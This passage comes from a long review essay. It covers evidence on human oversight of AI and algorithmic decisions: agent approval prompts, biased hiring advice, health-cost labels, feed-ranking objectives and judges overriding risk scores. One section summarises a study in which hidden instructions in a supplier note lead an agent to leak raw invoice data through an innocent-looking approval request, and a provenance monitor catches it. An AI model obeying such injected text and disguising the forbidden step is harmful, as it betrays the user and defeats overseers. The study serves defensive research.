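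The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Across the 35 participants who wrote rules, there were 245 overreaching actions. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 run. Participants were asked about the other 199 and approved 133 of them, so 148 overreaching actions ran in total.

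The rule-writers' result depended heavily on those approvals. If they had refused the 199 prompts as often as the first group refused its own, they would have blocked about 119 of them. Adding the 31 blocked by rule gives 150 of 245, or 61 per cent, slightly better than the first group's result. Some of the gap in approval rates is expected because people who wrote "never" had already removed actions they disliked from the prompts. But this sorting cannot explain why the rule-writers blocked less overreach in total. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already been careful. Yan's data cannot be used to test that explanation, and the comparison of approval rates was exploratory.

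Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", ten chose "never" and two chose "allow". They did not know what the day would bring, so they had a reason to keep the choice open, as Simon's employer does with the secretary. But waiting helps only if the later decision is better informed or more careful, and theirs was apparently neither. Before the simulated day, participants had said what the assistant should do in a few example cases. They later approved 24 of the 56 prompts that matched a case where they had answered "never".

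Yan's result is weaker evidence against advance rules than the headline suggests, because four-fifths of the rules decided nothing in advance. It is better evidence that people offered early control may decline to use it. The three designs also differed in several ways, including how many prompts people saw and when they had to think about permissions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of writing rules. The four categories were so broad that "Never spend money" would have stopped the airport ride along with the lounge pass. Narrower rules might have led more people to decide in advance.

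Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, to bring its size closer to the others. In the original randomised sample, which had only 16 rule-writers, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points. A more serious problem is that it is unclear what counts as an error. In the group that approved everything, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user had not asked for but many people would welcome.

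The rules reduced interruptions from 18 prompts to an average of 10.9. Counting the time spent writing the rules, the people who wrote them saved about 13 seconds, too little to distinguish from chance. They felt as much in control as the other groups, although more of the assistant's improper actions went unstopped.

Yan's participants who approved each action blocked a far larger share of the bad ones than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read sentences about money and messages, and seven of their 18 decisions concerned overreach. Anthropic's testers read computer commands, one of which was dangerous. Checkers seem to do better when bad requests are common and easy to understand, but nobody has varied these two conditions in a single experiment with either group.

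### Prompts that show the consequence

Checking decisions one at a time is difficult partly because an approval prompt can leave out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request is forbidden because of the copying several steps earlier, but a careful person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it, since the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

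Hossain and colleagues divided 80 unpaid volunteers equally among four versions of the prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. The first version gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of events. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around a single statement of the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. This version did not indicate whether the action broke the instructions.

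| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95 per cent credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. For violations that ran through several intermediate files, volunteers approved seven of 30 with each version. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and with 20 people in each group, a few unusually careful volunteers could shift the results.

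Still, the share of violations let through varied by a factor of more than two across the four groups, even though they had the same authority and nearly the same task. The designer of the prompt influenced every decision the volunteers later made. Their checks also depended on an instruction the user had given earlier. If the user had never written "summary totals only", even the clearest account of the file's history would not have shown that sending it was wrong.

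In the study, the researchers supplied the facts. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether software could find the violations by tracking which files came from which sources. Their monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the rate of unsafe effects that the agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent, with slight disruption to harmless tasks.

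### Professionals and discriminatory advice

Most of these participants were new to the tasks they checked. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, instead ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who hire and lend for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2024 as *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

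The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. The applicants added up sets of numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" one used gender and nationality among other facts, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The "fair" one ignored both, which reduced measured accuracy from about 91 or 92 per cent to 84.5 per cent, although the researchers had no separate set of applicants to test this on.

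Each professional then chose between two applicants twelve times, with the fair adviser, the generic adviser or no adviser. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had actually performed. The researchers told them that relying on the generic adviser might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, and the professionals followed the generic adviser about as readily as the fair one. Without any adviser, they had tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair adviser, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic one, they favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The choice of model therefore affected whether they favoured men, even though a trained person made every final decision. The experiment comes close to testing the weak claim, because it varies an early choice while people continue to check decisions. But it does not vary the checking,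 since no group let the AI decide alone.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and they ended up earning no more with an adviser than without one. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, and say they did not find automation bias. Although the professionals often rejected the advice, it still shifted their choices slightly, and over thousands of decisions these small shifts produced a measurable bias against women.

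Professionals who said they preferred men chose men more often, and a fair AI adviser neither strengthened nor weakened that link compared with a generic adviser or none. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that overseers overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, but these figures support only a weaker version of that claim. In later interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clearer rules for overriding and continuous monitoring of results.

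A hiring experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result, according to *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in the trade magazine HRD. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to follow the bias in the advice.

### When the AI narrows the options

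An AI can also leave the final choice to a person but remove some of the alternatives. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind, they had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on their group, participants could choose any of the six, or only the four, two or one that the AI had not greyed out.

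People with a single option chose faster and saved the drone more often than everyone else. This was bound to happen, because the options left always included the correct action in the nine rounds that counted. The number of options made no reliable difference to overall accuracy among groups with at least two.

A less reliable AI would change the result. If people choosing freely from six actions are right 60 per cent of the time, leaving them only the AI's top-ranked action helps if that action is right more often than that, and harms if it is right less often. A person with only one button cannot correct a mistake. Like Romer and Rosenthal's approver, she faces a disastrous fallback, because doing nothing would crash the drone. Any remaining human influence lies with whoever decided how the AI would shorten the list.

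Participants with one option felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than those with more options, and the gap widened over the session. Having two options was enough to avoid most of this. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, people felt equally in control under designs that protected them to different degrees. Feelings of control seem to follow the visible number of choices more closely than results, so a firm could keep its engineers content by giving them two options while making the important decisions elsewhere.

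### Averages across many experiments

Individual experiments differ too much to give a general success rate for human checkers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The measure was Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

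On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from the same set of experiments show how this happens. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent, so people's changes to the AI's answers spoiled more cases than they improved. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent, so their changes improved more cases than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. This fits the theory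 of late decisions, in which waiting for a reviewer helps only if she knows enough.

These experiments mostly predate the wide use of generative AI, which produces text, images or code. A follow-up by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative systems, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The results followed the same pattern, with people using AI doing better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

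The follow-up also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Someone has to arrange that division before the work starts, so the finding favours control through early choices, but the evidence is thin. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as a lead for future experiments. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the figures for the follow-up, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

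Averages of this kind also typically count every wrong answer equally, so they can undervalue a checker who prevents a rare disaster.

### From planted errors to real work

All these results depend on someone knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that nobody can judge whether an overseer's decision was biased without knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. For many real tasks, people disagree about that outcome or change their minds about it. The analysis concludes that for now only expert testimony could prove that automation bias had affected a decision. Real-world hiring data is also almost impossible to get, according to Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study, quoted in HRD.

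Planting errors solves both problems but usually makes errors far too common. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were violations. If only one request in a thousand were a violation, and people behaved as the volunteers with the best prompt did, they would stop the violation about three times in four but also refuse about 140 of the 999 harmless requests. Engineers would probably become more lenient once they saw how rarely their refusals were right, and a 20-minute session is too short to show by how much.

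The participants' lack of local knowledge biases the results in the other direction. A participant hired for an afternoon could not know that a machine that looks idle prepares the annual tax filing. An engineer who does know might refuse to delete it, even after approving two hundred routine deletions. The best argument for late checking rests on this kind of knowledge. The experiments leave it out, along with the deadlines and pressure from colleagues that might stop her from using it.

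Airport security offers a way to combine the two. Scanners insert images of fictitious weapons among the real luggage so that supervisors can measure how many the screeners catch during ordinary shifts. A firm could similarly plant harmless test requests among its engineers' permission prompts. It would learn how many the engineers catch on their own systems after months of answering prompts, but only for the kinds of error it planted.

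## What changes when the objective of a deployed system is changed

The founding study of a change to a system's objective, rather than to the checks on its decisions, comes from American health care.

### Health costs as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing help and appointments. Places are limited, so software ranks the patients. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used ranking algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs and predictions and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get for a commercial product.

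The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Those costs were the model's *label*, the quantity it learns to predict. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who saw background information and considered whether the programme would help. Patients with lower scores were not considered.

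Judged by cost, the label it predicted, the algorithm treated Black and White patients alike. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and work, which affect poor patients even when they have insurance, and to Black patients' lower trust in doctors and unequal treatment by doctors. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same predicted cost, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

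To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a ranking without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm has in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3 per cent of patients under each.

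| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, though it stayed far below 46.5 per cent. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so an engineer comparing their accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant.

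The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The analysis used stored records, so it does not measure how many patients gained a place.

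### What the doctors had corrected

Doctors reviewed many of these patients before enrolment, so the same data can be used to make a rough comparison of the objective with case-by-case judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the programme with groups of the same size that they had selected by simple rules.

| Who enters the programme | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
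|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar cost scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar cost scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The doctors' decisions and other practical factors raised the Black share by 0.9 percentage points over random choice, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Ranking by predicted health instead of predicted cost raised the share by 12 points.

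The third row complicates the lesson about early and late control. That simulation keeps the cost score and changes only which patients are chosen among those with similar scores, and it still adds 8.6 points. The doctors therefore had considerable latitude, at least for patients above the 55th percentile, but used little of it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority without the information to exercise it. They might have chosen very differently if they had seen a prediction of each patient's health next to the cost score. The simulations leave out reasons for enrolment that the records do not show, so some of the doctors' choices may have been better than they appear.

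### What happened afterwards

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", Government Technology reported. The researchers had said the same and were objecting to that design. According to a news report stored in the AI Incident Database, Optum reproduced the findings but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". New York's financial and health regulators told the company either to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

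Some of the same researchers later worked with dozens of organisations and found many more stand-in measures of this kind. They report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) that predicting the wrong thing was a far more common cause of bias than predicting the right thing inaccurately. For example, clinics predict which patients will miss appointments using past missed appointments of every kind, although many people miss appointments because they cannot get there. Lenders have data on income but not on creditworthiness, and courts have data on arrests but not on crimes committed.

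More data does not necessarily help a model whose label is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the health-cost case to examine which risk factors a model should use. Its general result is that designers should leave out a factor if, given the other factors in the model, it is positively associated with the stand-in label and negatively associated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

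Chronic conditions are also a stand-in, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Even patients in great need may benefit little from a service. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who has high predicted costs but can gain little from a nurse's telephone call. The paper reports a change of objective in a working service in Washington State for adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. All 9,266 patients were in the top 30 per cent for predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. In September 2024, one group of clinics began ranking them by how much the service was likely to reduce that risk, while the other group kept ranking by the risk itself. The care teams received a monthly list and did not know which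 method had produced it.

Over four months, the clinics that changed had an estimated 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patient-months than they would have had without the change (95 per cent confidence interval 72.0 to 113.0). The teams reached similar proportions of patients in this group and the comparison group, so the gain apparently came from reaching different people. Unlike Obermeyer and colleagues' simulations, this result is based on what happened to patients.

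The size of the effect is harder to believe. The teams engaged about 31 per cent of the patients, and visits among those patients fell by 208.4 per 1,000 patient-months, which accounts for a reduction of only about 64 across the whole group. The other 28 or so of the overall reduction must come from patients the service never engaged, from chance, or from something else that changed at those clinics. The clinics and Waymark, the company that runs the service, chose who would switch instead of randomising. Waymark also earns its income from reductions in hospital use, and some of the researchers work there.

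### Reordering a feed

Social media companies usually rank posts by *engagement*, a prediction of whether the user will like, share, reply to or linger on each one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compares this ranking with a newest-first feed. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the user about each tweet.

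The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations (the typical spread of the ratings), and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users felt slightly worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17. They liked the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06) but liked the political ones less (−0.18). Twitter's tests had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it met its objective while selecting political posts that users said they did not want.

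Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same 20 or so tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. Anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's own side declined, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility. The simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it gives little evidence of what a platform could do with millions.

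Another approach is to put a social aim into the ranking. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) turned social scientists' measures of anti-democratic attitudes into an objective for ranking posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on people's own feeds on X (formerly Twitter). Participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared, so the researchers did not need the company's cooperation. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

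The 1,256 people in the study took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were left unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, the extension then moved flagged posts far down the feed for half the participants. In the other, it added flagged posts that matched the participant's politics. The control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100.

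| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |

A change of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is small, and the confidence intervals barely exclude zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties, which makes it sound larger. The effects on anger did not appear in the survey after the experiment. But the treatment lasted only one week, and 74 per cent of participants noticed no effect on their use of X, which makes it hard for users to object to the choice of objective. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, reposts or likes, so a platform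 might be able to adopt such an objective without losing much engagement, though a larger study could reveal a modest loss.

Other changes to ranking have had no measurable effect on polarisation. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election and gave some of them a newest-first feed. Up to three months later, these users' hostility towards the other party had not changed significantly. Piccardi and colleagues argue that a newest-first feed changes too many things at once to have a clear effect, whereas their own experiment changed only the kind of post they suspected of causing harm. Duration may also matter, because their experiment lasted a week and cannot show whether the effect persists.

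An experiment on X by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, suggests why removing an objective can have less effect than introducing it. Over seven weeks, users whom the researchers moved from a newest-first feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on some current issues, but users moved the other way did not become less conservative on them. The algorithm had led users to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

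### Buttons for individual recommendations

Users can also object to one recommendation at a time. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's browser extension added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. Mozilla then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

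Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, "Dislike" prevented 12 per cent and "Not interested" prevented 11 per cent. YouTube objected that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or points of view. That is a fair criticism of Mozilla's measure, since someone who rejects one cooking video may still want others, but many users probably expect "Not interested" to do more than it did.

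*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) later reported a much more favourable result. The study used automated accounts that first watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of that topic's recommendations from the home page, though no method had much effect on the suggestions next to a playing video. The automated accounts had short, simple histories and pressed the button persistently, whereas Mozilla's volunteers had watched for years, so each press was one signal among all the other data YouTube held about them. In the later study's survey, 44 per cent of American users did not know that the button existed.

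The buttons therefore give people who find them and keep using them real but uneven influence. The objective stays the same for everyone else, and Milli and colleagues note that platforms receive such feedback too rarely for it to replace engagement as the main target.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

A new objective can also create new problems. In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the site's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. According to internal documents reported on by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, the company turned this aim into a points system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30.

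Angry arguments produce many long comments. Publishers and political parties noticed that divisive posts now spread further, and some European parties told Facebook that they had shifted towards negative messages as a result. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and hostile content were especially common among reshared posts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Health costs were a poor stand-in even before anyone had tried to influence the score, whereas comments may have been a reasonable sign of a meaningful exchange until Facebook began rewarding them and people who wanted attention adapted.

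In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction in its formula to zero, according to documents that the *Washington Post* described in 2021. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, while their activity stayed the same. This supports the view that objectives have large effects, but it is also evidence against trusting the people who set them to get them right the first time.

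### How people discover a faulty objective

Nobody at Facebook could have predicted every kind of post that the points would reward. One warning came from Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, who wrote to Facebook about a single divisive article that had drawn thousands of comments, many of them hostile.

Standard tests would have missed the problem with health costs because they compare a model's predictions with its label. The *Playbook* warns that no routine check can reveal a wrong target, and that a person has to state the ideal one. Software can then help compare alternatives. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on data from the health-cost case and could distinguish the biased label from a better one using 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the records. The method still requires someone to have proposed the better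 label and recorded it.

A proposal for a new objective can come from knowledge of individual cases. When the *Playbook*'s team examined how one hospital decided which emergency patients to see first, it asked doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they would not want to miss. Data scientists turned the list into diagnoses and test results, and found that the existing method caught critical conditions much more often in White patients than in Black patients. The people who handle cases one at a time thus helped write the new objective, although they had worked with the old one for years without correcting it.

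This supports examining outcomes more than supervising each decision. Obermeyer and colleagues found the pattern by comparing thousands of patients. A doctor looking at one Black patient with a middling score would see nothing odd. Individual appeals matter more when the system has the facts of a case wrong, because officials would not find a mistake in a particular family's file by improving the objective. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) cites governments that used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from flawed data and without a chance to appeal. In the Netherlands, a scandal over such a system brought down the government in 2021.

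### Which cases get published

Most of these studies examined objectives already suspected of causing harm. Researchers have less reason to study a system that seems to work, and journals have less reason to publish the result. The known effects of changing an objective are therefore probably larger than the effect of changing one picked at random. Comparing these effects with those of checking each decision also favors changing the objective, because a bad objective attracts attention only after the people checking decisions have failed to correct the harm.

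There is some evidence that some risk models have better-chosen targets. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm, tested two of its own diagnosis-based risk models for older Americans using Obermeyer and colleagues' definition of bias, and reported no sign of racial bias. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence, but such results rarely appear in the research literature.

Narayanan argues that even among known harms, companies and governments could adequately fix only a small number by treating them as cases of algorithmic bias. His examples include Amazon's decision to scrap a tool for screening job applicants. In many other cases, he traces the harm to a broken institution or missing rights of appeal, which a new label would not change.

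An organisation could use its own systems to get a less biased estimate of how often the choice of objective makes much difference. The first step in the *Playbook* is to list every algorithm in use, including those that nobody has complained about. The organisation could then draw a random sample from the list and test an alternative objective for each algorithm on past records.

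## Records of officials and professionals who can override a score

Records can also show whether case-by-case checking works. Courts, employers and child-welfare agencies have used risk scores for years, and their files show who followed the score, who overrode it and often what happened next. Unlike most experiments, these files cover real decisions by people trained for the job. The main files end by early 2020 and concern simple statistical scores, so they are dated by the standards of current AI.

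### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a judge decides which of 100 defendants to release before trial. She releases 80, and 13 of them (16 per cent) fail, meaning that they miss a court date or are arrested again. An algorithm that released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would free 70 of the same people, nine of whom failed, and ten whom she kept in jail. Nobody knows what those ten would have done, so the algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 9 in 80 (11 per cent), if none of them would have failed, to 19 in 80 (24 per cent), if all of them would have. Employers' records have the same gap, because they don't show how long rejected applicants would have stayed.

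*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large American city. Defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to get into trouble than those released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so this gap alone doesn't show that the overrides were bad. The fair comparison is with the people whom the algorithm would have released in their place.

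Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the court's rota. Each defendant faced a more or less random judge from among those who might cover a given shift. Some judges released almost everyone whose score fell below a certain level. Their defendants' later conduct therefore shows roughly how the whole low-scoring group behaves when free, including people whom a stricter judge would have detained. Where no judge released everybody, they extrapolated the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

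They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a strict judge would otherwise look accurate merely for having released few defendants. The rota allowed them to reach a much narrower estimate. If they had instead assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

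### Judges who overrule a risk score

The study, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detention for the riskiest 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of those recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release, or 18 per cent overall. Judges affected the outcome, since a defendant's chance of release ranged from just above 70 per cent with the strictest judge to over 95 per cent with the most lenient.

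Under the judges' decisions, misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing at random, though the second figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6. Misconduct would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if the city had released everyone, compared with 15.9 per cent among the people the judges released. These figures suggest that the judges detained people who were safer than the ones they released, but the margin of error is too wide to be sure.

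The other 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm. Luck does not seem to explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. The better judges also tended to have smaller gaps in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues, and neither years of experience nor a law degree predicted which judges would do better.

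The weaker and better judges differed mainly in how they used facts that the score left out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although these facts were of little use in predicting risk. They also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing a case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

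These results assume that misconduct is the only outcome that matters. That assumption is reasonable here because the law required these judges to consider nothing else, and because the results held when the researchers counted only violent arrests or weighted offences by their cost to society. However, arrests depend partly on where the police look.

### Hiring tests and sentencing scores

Employers' records support the same conclusion, though the evidence is weaker. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that recruited for a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire anyone they chose. Retention mattered a great deal to the firms because half the workers who left did so within 99 days, often after weeks of paid training. Introducing the test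 lengthened the average stay by about 15 per cent, according to the NBER's research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better colour rating. Since they could not observe how the rejected applicants would have done, they compared recruiters with one another. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for the scores of the people who had applied. This is the opposite of what we would expect if recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. In the firms that measured output, the researchers found no sign that these recruiters had given up longer stays in exchange for higher productivity.

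The data cover 445 managers and 91,000 hires but don't record job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined an offer would appear to have ignored the test. The finding also concerns people who made many exceptions, so it may not apply to a recruiter who overrules the test twice a year for good reason.

Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing offenders, so their overrides are harder to call mistakes. After its legislature voted to abolish parole in 1994, Virginia introduced risk scores at sentencing to keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison (*Assessing Risk*, *Judicature*). In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. The scores did not detectably improve public safety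 or reduce incarceration. A 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Systematic departures from the score suggest that the judges had aims it did not include. For example, a judge may give a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because he is young, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. That sentence might be defensible as a punishment even if it would be wrong as a prediction of his risk. Such overrides show a disagreement about the objective, which counting later arrests cannot settle.

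### Call workers and a faulty score

The strongest field evidence for supervising each decision comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to send for investigation. In August 2016, the county began giving these workers a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home or reported again. The highest removal scores make an investigation "mandatory", but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

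After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool left out parts of some families' histories and displayed the wrong score. No agency could ethically have caused such errors as an experiment, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, were able to recalculate the scores and compare the workers' decisions with both versions.

| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
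|---|---|---|
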